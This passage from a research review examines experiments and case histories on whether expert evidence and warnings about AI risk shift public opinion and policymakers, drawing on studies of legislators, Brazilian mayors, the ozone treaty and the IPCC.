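Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test supports the narrower claim that Americans who have to choose find these particular messages about jobs and children more compelling. Unlike Trippenbach and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi had a control group, and they found that existential headlines changed what people believed. The two results are compatible, because a message can rank last among several and still have an effect.

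Concern about jobs may not lead to political demands either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, telling different groups that experts expected transformative AI to arrive at different dates, from 2026 to 2060. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change support for government responses such as retraining.

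Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure on legislators over jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers. They accept that such a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Their message test did not measure whether the pressure would lead to the broader rules, which depends on how legislators respond.

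### Change without a control group

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The respondents' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

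| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The newcomers' shift is hard to explain as random variation, but chance could easily explain the experts' shift. If experts who change their minds are equally likely to move up or down, two who change will both move down a quarter of the time.

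Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the arguments. Attendees had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to worry, and some may have felt pressure to agree even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left unconvinced may have been less likely to answer again. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People impressed by the talk may have decided that they must have known little before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

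Wilson's pilot also lacked a control group, and it relied on participants' own reports of how their views had changed, which is a weaker measure than the Harvard survey's before-and-after answers. About 80% of participants said they had become more supportive of federal regulation of AI, but someone who already supported regulation and liked the text might well say so without having changed their mind.

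Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so they can be compared fairly with each other. A story about gradual loss of control had the highest average scores, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally had the lowest. But with only 25 readers per text, the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation).

Wilson also cites an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228 as evidence that reading had a moderate impact on concern. But Cohen's f measures how far the four texts' averages differ from one another. It would be zero if those averages were equal, even if every text had greatly increased concern.

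### Why people reject the 2023 statement

In a Rethink Priorities poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the objections by theme. The most common objection was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more. Other respondents doubted that AI would cause extinction, thought it was not a threat yet, or expected people to keep it under control.

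These objections call for different replies. More signatures from experts might sway someone who doubts the danger. They would do little to persuade someone who accepts the danger but objects to ranking it alongside nuclear war, because that ranking is partly a judgement about values. Wilson heard another kind of doubt from friends and family, who said that people always fear new technology and always turn out fine. Telling them that experts were worried seemed to persuade some of them more than others.

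People's explanations of their own opinions are uncertain evidence, though. Someone may dislike the statement for no clear reason and mention climate change only because they were asked for a reason. A researcher could test whether priorities drive the disagreement by removing the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war for a random half of respondents and checking whether more of them agree.

### Who delivers the warning

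People may also react to who is speaking. One suggestion is that they look to people like themselves, and that warnings about AI come mostly from white men. A simple version of this idea predicts that women would be less worried than men, but Rethink Priorities found women more supportive of a pause and of regulation. This evidence is indirect because the surveys did not vary who delivered the message.

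*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post named one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. Participants, who took part in April 2026, then rated the post's credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in AI and in science. Zhang has released the data and design, but the release gives no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. No post named a former employee of an AI company as its source, and the experiment included no question about policy.

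Field's experiment on AI experts came closer to that comparison by accident. One group read about the fears of Stuart Russell, an academic, and another read an excerpt by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. But the texts made different arguments, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown that the messenger mattered. A proper test would attribute the same text to different people. An employee who gives up a salary to speak might seem more sincere than a chief executive, or more likely to hold a grudge.

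### The missing test of expert worry

No published randomised experiment appears to have compared members of the public who were told what share of AI experts are worried with those who were not. AI Impacts surveyed Americans about arguments for AI risk, but *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* calls this a "casual little survey".

One of Wilson's four texts comes nearest, citing the 5% figure for extinction risk from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's ranking of AI as the most likely cause of extinction and the famous signatories of the 2023 pause letter, so even with a control group, Wilson could not have isolated the effect of the figure.

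Using figures from the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers could tell one group that 51% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, tell another that 49% put it lower, and give a third an unrelated statistic. If the first two groups then held very different views, the choice of headline would matter more than what AI researchers believe. The experimenters should also ask participants about a particular bill and its costs. They would need about 1,900 people in each group if the effect on policy support were as small as in the large US climate experiment (d = 0.09).

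## Experiments with legislators and officials

Campaigners who brief officials directly need to know whether officials change their views in response to new information, and there are reasons to expect either answer. An official who misjudges a housing policy may harm her own town and lose her seat, so she has more reason than most voters to get the facts right. But in Zaller's theory, people who follow politics closely, as politicians do, are the best at rejecting messages that conflict with their party.

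### Three expert findings, two parties

For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed 690 local and state policymakers in the United States, including some legislative staff. He chose three policy debates in which one party welcomes the expert finding and the other does not. A randomly chosen group read one sentence stating that experts from several universities had examined the issue and reached a certain conclusion. Lee then asked respondents what percentage of such experts held that view and whether they themselves supported the policy.

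The table shows officials' policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 best fits the experts' finding. It gives the average for officials who had not read the sentence and how much higher the average was for those who had.

| Experts' finding | Democrats | Change | Republicans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges do not increase drug use | 80 | +4 | 51 | +2 |
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | 51 | +8 | 61 | +9 |
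| Rent control does not make more affordable housing available | 35 | +6 | 64 | +11 |

With both parties combined, the shifts were 4, 8 and 9 points, though the 4-point shift could easily be chance. They are much larger than the shift in the big US climate experiment, where the 97% message raised support for action by about 1.3 points on the same scale. One likely reason is that Lee's sentences addressed the specific point people disagree on about the policy, whereas the climate message didn't mention policy. The shifts are still small next to the 29-point gap between the parties on both needle exchanges and rent control.

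Lee concludes that officials move towards the evidence whether or not it suits them, but his appendix gives some grounds for caution. When Lee counted only whether officials took the experts' side, the sentence about rent control persuaded 5% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans. Without the sentence, 13% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans opposed rent control, so among those who could still change sides, it persuaded about one in 17 Democrats and two in five Republicans. Lee takes this as stronger evidence that partisanship operates alongside the wish to be accurate. On needle exchanges, 45% of Democrats in the control group already gave the strongest possible support, so they could not become more supportive, and this may have hidden a difference between the parties.

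The survey may also have encouraged officials to defer to experts. Before showing them the sentence, Lee asked how important expert evidence would be to them on the issue, and officials who had just called it very important may not have wanted to ignore it.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's public code and found the study "nearly perfectly replicable", with minor inconsistencies between the code and the article. This makes a calculation error unlikely. But they did not survey new officials or test whether the effect would recur.

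### Officials follow the evidence they see

A newer experiment comes closer to such a test. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how Daniel Bergan and three colleagues showed 232 elected local officials either strong or weak evidence about policies such as cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. The strong evidence came from multiple studies with large samples, and the weak evidence came from single small studies or anecdotes. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 17 points on a 100-point scale. Weak evidence had almost no effect.

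Bergan also tested rent control, and strong evidence made officials more favourable to it, whereas Lee's sentence had made officials less favourable. Both messages may be true, since rent control could protect existing tenants without adding any homes. But an official who saw only one of them would have moved in the direction its sender chose. In a real debate lobbyists would present both sides, which neither experiment did. Officials who respond to evidence can therefore be persuaded by anyone who can select it, including an AI company that opposes a rule.

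Politicians can also misread evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about how well public and private providers performed. Their answers depended heavily on what they already thought. Psychologists call this tendency motivated reasoning and have often found it in voters. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this bias, but it made the politicians rely more on their prior attitudes.

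The Danish politicians had to interpret the figures themselves, while Lee's officials read a one-sentence conclusion, which is harder to misread. Public and private provision is also close to the core of the left-right divide, where the advocacy coalition framework predicts that beliefs are hardest to change. If the length of the evidence is what matters, a long assessment report on AI might give a hostile legislator more to misinterpret than a one-line statement, even though the report is better evidence.

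### Clicks, webinars and pledges

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compared three kinds of email. One offered expert information with a fact sheet, another told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and the control gave only background on the think tank. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

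Both figures are relative to the share of control offices that engaged. Neither the abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's summary for the London School of Economics gives that share, so the table shows what the increases would amount to at three invented base rates.

| Control offices that engaged | Added by expert information | Added by stories |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
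| 10% | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |

If a third of the offices received each kind of email and 5% of the control group engaged, about 122 control offices would have engaged, compared with 156 that received expert information and 163 that received a story. A difference of seven offices between groups of more than 2,400 is well within chance, which is consistent with Schiff and Schiff's conclusion that the two approaches worked equally well. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic and technological competition, even though competition and innovation dominated the federal documents. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more.

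An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. That person could be an aide, and a legislator who opposes regulation may click to find out what its supporters are planning. The control email linked to the organisation's website, while the others linked to a fact sheet or story, so part of the difference may be because people are more likely to click on a story about a wrongful arrest than on a home page. The experiment is good evidence about exposure, but Schiff and Schiff did not measure what anyone believed afterwards.

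Engagement and support can even move in opposite directions, so an advocate who judges her emails only by clicks would miss a loss of support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues tested whether politicians respond better to one another than to scientists. They invited 5,298 local politicians in France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Britain and the United States to a real webinar on cutting local carbon emissions, sending some invitations on behalf of a climate scientist and others on behalf of a fellow politician. The scientist attracted more interest everywhere except the United States, although the researchers had expected the politician to do better. American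 officials responded less to the scientist, and Republicans accounted for most of that difference.

Five days after the webinar, the organisers emailed the politicians a link to register a climate pledge. The scientist's invitations did not lead to more pledges. Pereira and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say nobody should expect a cold email to cause lasting policy change.

Some of the British and American invitations also included local polling on climate change. On average, this did not raise interest. But among American officials who saw the polling, interest and willingness to make a commitment were higher where local support for climate action was higher. There was no such pattern among those who had not seen it. This gives some support to campaigners who start with the public, as long as they focus on an official's own voters and the official sees the polling.

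Face-to-face briefings are closer to what ControlAI and MIRI do. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that he worked for a caucus in a southern legislature, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators. The Niskanen Center's introduction to the interview takes the optimistic view that lawmakers follow cues from their best-informed colleagues and adjust when those colleagues change position. If so, a briefing can influence legislators who never attended it, and comparing briefed with unbriefed legislators understates the effect because some of the information reaches both groups.

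### When a finding changed what municipalities did

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the help of a national confederation of municipalities.

The first experiment measured the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, who estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to see the results of a study of such a programme. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw the results generally moved their estimates towards them, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials dismissed unwelcome results.

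In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session. A presenter described studies showing that reminder letters increase tax payment, and each mayor received a printed summary. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality sent such letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities did. A mayor's attendance at the session raised that probability by 10 percentage points.

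The 10-point increase applies to mayors who attended. Across all the mayors invited, the increase would be about 0.38 × 10, or 3.8 points, which is roughly 33 extra municipalities out of 881. For a campaign that counts everyone it contacts, 3.8 points is the right comparison.

Hjort and colleagues think the research findings caused the change, partly because beliefs about the letters also changed lastingly, including among the mayors' tax officials. But some mayors may only have learned that the letters exist, or been reminded that unpaid taxes were a problem. A recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The researchers found no increase in financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy, which is some evidence that the session did more than draw attention to taxes.

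The policy was also easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and a Brazilian mayor has considerable power to act alone. The mayors who attended therefore faced few of the later obstacles that a legislator does, such as finding a majority.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications, such as rewording a letter. Although the cities knew the results, they adopted one of the new versions after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter or email that the city already sent, rather than created a new one.

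These cities had taken part in the trials themselves, so they had access to the results and reason to trust them. DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. When a trial improves an existing letter, the better version can go out with the next mailing, while a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for sending it. Their 27% is the share of trials that led to adoption, so it can't be compared with the 10 points in Brazil, which measure the effect of giving mayors information. The two studies are consistent if some Brazilian mayors didn't act because they lacked information, while the American cities were held back by routine. A government that accepts the case for testing AI models could still fail to act on it, as the American cities often did with their trial results, if no agency already has a procedure to which it could add the tests.

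### What officials look for in a study

In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 people in US local government pairs of invented programmes and asked which one they would recommend, if either. Participants saw up to 15 facts about each programme, including how well it worked, how researchers had evaluated it and what it cost. The study was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary many features of the options at once to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

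| Difference between programmes | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of requiring new ones | +5.4 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
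| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

A large effect mattered just as much to participants whether it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. Participants even rated studies with large effects as more rigorous when nothing else about the studies differed, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. Large effects also drew more than 10 points more recommendations when presented as percentage changes rather than percentage-point changes. So an advocate who writes that a programme "cut evictions by 50%" will be more persuasive than one who writes that it cut them from 4% to 2%.

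This seems to contradict Bergan's finding that only strong evidence persuades, and Hjort and colleagues' finding that Brazilian officials gave more weight to larger studies. But the Brazilian officials saw only each study's size and location, so size was hard to overlook. In the conjoint experiment, size appeared alongside a dozen other facts, as it would in a real briefing. Bergan's strong and weak messages came from different real sources, so they may have differed in more than rigour.

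Fewer than 1% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part. Of those who did, 2.5% (about 43 people) held elected office, and 72% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The experiment shows how this group, mostly managers and staff, assesses programmes, which matters because staff often decide what reaches a politician. *Who do bureaucrats believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reports an experiment in which officials likewise relied on mental shortcuts to decide which outside research was credible. These experiments did not test whether officials judge claims about danger in the same way. If they do, a dramatic estimate of the risk from AI could persuade them more than a well-supported modest one, which over time would harm the experts whose estimates were wrong.

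Most of these experiments gave officials favourable evidence about a policy, but Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, studied responses to unfavourable evidence. With the Illinois treasurer's office, they emailed 734,070 residents to test whether small payments would persuade families to open college savings accounts. The payments had no detectable effect, though several states already offer similar ones. Briscese and List then asked state officials who run these programmes to predict the result, and showed the actual result to a randomly chosen group of them.

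Briscese and List found that the officials had been too optimistic. Those who saw the result became less keen to expand the payments and would have moved money into new evaluations of the programme. A campaigner would hope for this response to evidence, but the same officials also became less interested in policy experiments in general, which one disappointing trial did not justify. Members of the public who saw the result still supported experiments but trusted the government body responsible less. Explaining why unexpected results are useful restored part of that trust.

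### Officials' views on AI before and after ChatGPT

None of the experiments measured whether officials changed their minds about AI, but a survey run twice shows how opinion among officials shifted. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 about a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

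| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effects by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effects by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, more than sampling error can explain, and the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. There was no randomly chosen group of officials without ChatGPT for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the change it caused. Hatz and colleagues accept that other events may have contributed. These could include the March 2023 expert letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement, which appeared in late May while the second survey was under way. The officials may also have tried ChatGPT or heard more about AI from constituents.

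Officials can agree that government should regulate AI and still have most of the policy left to decide. Across both waves, 72% of officials thought rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would be beneficial, and 58% opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI. The same share thought their local government would probably have to make such decisions in the next few years, so for most officials the decisions were hypothetical.

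*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2% of those invited, between late 2021 and early 2022. Most in both parties said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and many Republicans wanted looser oversight.

Jacobson and colleagues also asked whom legislators would listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups. This suggests that AI researchers began with more credibility among Republicans than climate scientists have, at least before the parties took sides.

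Jacobson and colleagues then traced several state laws and found that how sponsors described the problem affected which legislators would support the bill. In Idaho in 2019, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the sponsor emphasised transparency and dropped the requirement. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later, a Colorado bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The Idaho legislators reached agreement because the bill changed, and there is no sign that either side changed its mind about bias. The cases include only bills that became law, so they cannot show how often the Idaho approach fails.

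### From town halls to a national AI law

These studies best cover the early steps between evidence and outcomes. The email experiments tested exposure, Lee and the Brazilian beliefs experiment tested updating, and Lee and Bergan tested policy preferences. The mayors' experiment tested the whole path from a briefing to a working policy, but its design cannot separate the steps in between. Salience is almost untested. No official in these experiments had to give up something else she wanted, or oppose her party's leaders, to act on what she had learned.

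In the hypothetical chamber described earlier, a bill to license frontier AI has 44 votes and needs 51. If its sponsors invited all 56 opponents to a briefing and matched the results of the experiment in Brazil, 21 would attend and about two would switch, so the bill would fail with about 46 votes. Even this estimate assumes that senators would change their votes on a national licensing law as readily as mayors agreed to send out tax reminders.

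A national legislator probably would not respond as a town councillor does. National party leaders tell members how to vote, and companies will spend heavily to change a law that affects their profits. According to Motta, in *CISS Affiliate Matthew Motta Asks Whether Policymakers Should Be Focused on Scientific Expertise*, Republican members of Congress are less likely than Democrats to cite scientific papers, and Republican officials at many levels defer less to scientific experts. Local issues such as rent control can be heated too, but a town councillor rarely has to defend her vote on national television.

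The evidence about AI risk is also different. A researcher can run a trial of a tax letter, tell a mayor how much extra revenue to expect, and have the prediction confirmed within a year. No trial can test whether AI will cause human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely that is. None of these experiments presented officials with a disputed forecast, so they provide little evidence of how officials would respond to one. Officials might give it less weight, but those who feel uninformed about AI may rely on experts more than they would on housing, where they have opinions of their own.

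Researchers can study national politicians. In *When Do Politicians Pursue More Policy Information?*, Loewen, Rubenson and McAndrews ran a field experiment with 334 Canadian members of parliament during a contentious debate about the oil industry, offering them a webinar by experts or a written summary of it. But they measured whether members sought information, which is again exposure.

An experiment on legislators' votes would have too few participants to reliably detect small effects. Suppose researchers briefed a random half of the 535 members of the US Congress on an AI bill that half of all members would otherwise support. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the briefing changed support by about 12 percentage points, more than attending the session did in Brazil. The briefed members would also talk to the others, which would shrink the measured difference. Senators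 also choose which briefings to attend, as they did with the Senate's AI forums in 2023, so those who come may already be the most interested. For national laws and treaties, most of the evidence has to come from the history of particular decisions.

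## Ozone, climate change and recombinant DNA

Past decisions can test two strong claims about expert consensus. One is that consensus is necessary for policy change, so governments don't act while experts still disagree. The other is that consensus is sufficient, so governments act once experts agree. One clear counterexample refutes either claim. It is harder to establish why a government acted when it did. Historians try to do this with process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking the dated steps between the supposed cause and its effect.

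### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Companies once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

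DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, reconstruct its decisions with help from DuPont officials. Most of the dates below are theirs, but those of the 1978 ban and the Vienna Convention come from a timeline by Bass Connections, a Duke University programme.

| Date | Science | Policy and industry |
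|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | DuPont asks for two or three years of research before any rules; Oregon bans CFC sprays; Johnson Wax gives them up |
| 1978 | | The US bans non-essential CFC sprays |
| By 1980 | The US National Academy of Sciences predicts 16% ozone loss | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes wider limits; industry organises against them |
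| 1982–83 | The Academy lowers its estimate to 2–4% | Pressure for new rules fades; DuPont has stopped funding research on substitutes |
| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | The Vienna Convention creates a framework for protecting the ozone layer |
| 1986 | DuPont's scientists conclude that growing production would cause significant losses | DuPont supports international limits |
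| September 1987 | Researchers still dispute the cause of the hole | The Montreal Protocol requires a 50% cut in production by 2000 |
| March 1988 | An expert panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere | DuPont announces a complete phase-out within a week |
| June 1990 | | Governments agree to end production by 2000 |

When governments signed the treaty, the science was less settled than people later came to believe. Models predicted serious ozone losses if CFC production kept growing, and DuPont's scientists reached that conclusion under almost every scenario they tried. But nobody had predicted the ozone hole, the most alarming damage, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural processes had caused it. Aircraft measurements linked it to chlorine only after the signing. Governments therefore agreed to large cuts when forecasts of future losses agreed but there was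 no consensus on what had caused the hole.

The people who had to be persuaded included US regulators, DuPont's managers, and European governments whose companies still sold CFCs for spray cans. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits much of the persuasion to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. He says they gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. The members he identified, listed in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, include US State Department officials as well as Rowland and Molina. Allies inside government help explain why the scientists had so much influence, but if officials who agree with the scientists count as members, finding members in government is unsurprising.

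The rival explanation is that DuPont expected to profit. The collapse of the spray market had left US producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them, but customers would not switch while CFCs stayed cheap and available, so only governments could create the market. DuPont (1986) said it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if someone provided "the necessary incentives". A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that his industry makes its money at the beginning and end of a product's life cycle. The substitutes eventually earned more than CFCs had, according to CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007).

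Consumers had little reason to object. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute that cost ten times as much would add only $18 to the refrigerator's price.

Profit alone can't explain why DuPont changed sides in 1986. The company had identified possible CFC substitutes by the late 1970s, when its CFC business was already weak, yet it dropped the research and fought new rules. By 1986, the ozone hole had alarmed the public, EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut, and DuPont preferred a weaker treaty, which would also bind its European rivals, to strict US rules. Scientific evidence alone doesn't explain the change either, because DuPont still maintained in public that the science did not justify an immediate reduction.

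DuPont said that only science drove its 1988 decision to stop production entirely. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, so the new findings only sped up the move. Smith (1998) doubts that anyone can work out DuPont's true strategy, since it gave different reasons to different audiences. But she suggests that countries might not have signed without DuPont's assurance that substitutes were possible.

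Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies' control of the technology gave them power over what governments could demand, contrary to histories in which governments set a standard and companies simply adapt. The most plausible account combines these explanations. Scientists discovered a danger that no one else could have found, the resulting threat of regulation made substitutes attractive to DuPont, and the prospect of substitutes made the treaty acceptable to governments. Nobody knows whether governments would have agreed to the treaty if the substitutes had been unprofitable. The 1978 ban suggests that they might have, at least in a weaker form, because the US adopted it against DuPont's wishes and on weaker evidence. But spray-can makers had cheap alternatives and had begun to abandon CFCs before the government acted.

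### How governments agree on climate science

Climate change is the opposite case. Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and received its first report in 1990. They adopted a framework treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. A study of citation networks found that scientists were already reaching a consensus on human-caused warming in the early 1990s. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

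The IPCC does no research of its own. Under its published procedures (IPCC, 2018), it compiles lists of possible authors and selects from them. The authors write a draft, experts review it, and then governments and experts review a second draft. Each main report has a short summary for policymakers, which is the only part most politicians or journalists are likely to read.

The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. They "adopt" section by section a synthesis report, which combines the findings of several other reports. They "accept" the long underlying chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without debating each line. By contrast, the experts who write the International AI Safety Report control its final text.

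*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) explains that the scientists decide whether a proposed change to a summary fits the underlying report. This limits governments, but they can still make a sentence vaguer or have it removed. If delegates cannot reach consensus, the rules let them explain their differing views and have these recorded.

The first attempt at a synthesis, in 1990, nearly collapsed. The United States wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet Union wanted to mention benefits for farming, and Brazil brought a new study disputing the role of deforestation. Lobbyists for fossil-fuel companies and environmental groups could also suggest wording. The meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, after delegates gathered at the podium to shout at one another. For the second assessment, a co-chair asked lobbyists and other observers to leave the floor to governments.

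Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, measured how much this process changes the text. Eight summaries from two rounds of reports grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval. The researchers counted 886 revisions in the summary they knew best. The scientists had made 598 of these before the final meeting, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained.

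Governments made the cuts where money and responsibility were at stake. In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Governments also removed three figures showing emissions by region or income group. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of a more recent synthesis. A government that has approved a summary will find it hard to dismiss the findings later, but the summary may leave out the information most useful for deciding who should pay.

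Governments also use the IPCC to pursue disputes from the climate negotiations. In late 2025 they again failed to agree on a timetable for its next reports. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), many wanted the reports ready for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine them.

### Where the 97% comes from

The IPCC does not count how many scientists agree. The best-known count comes from Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, read 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011. Two people rated each abstract without seeing its authors or journal. They found that 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4%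 took no position. Leaving out the last group gives

32.6 / (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 97%

The paper's critics object to leaving out two-thirds of the abstracts. Cook and colleagues reply that scientists rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. They also emailed authors to ask them to rate their own full papers, but only 14% replied. In their ratings, over half of the papers whose abstracts took no position endorsed human-caused warming, and the figure among all self-rated papers that took a position was again 97%. An earlier 97% figure came from a much smaller survey. According to Skeptical Science, 75 of the 77 actively publishing climate scientists in that survey agreed that human activity was a significant factor.

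*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (Tol, 2014) raises more specific objections. Many of the abstracts were about the effects of climate change or about policy, such as carbon taxes, and so are not evidence of what causes warming. The raters also disagreed on a third of their first ratings. Tol estimated that about 7% of the final ratings were still wrong, assumed that correcting them would shift abstracts towards rejection, as earlier corrections had, and arrived at a consensus of 91%.

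In *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014), Cook's team say that this calculation assumes about 300 papers that don't exist. They seem to be right, since the raters had found only 78 rejections among some 4,000 abstracts that took a position, and a 91% consensus would require about 360. Tol's objection to counting policy papers is stronger, but he writes that he has "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

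A later study, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000. Its figure is a share of all papers, including those that take no position. By that measure, agreement in the 2013 study was also above 99%, so the difference between the published figures of 97% and 99% doesn't mean that agreement rose.

### Organised doubt and slow policy

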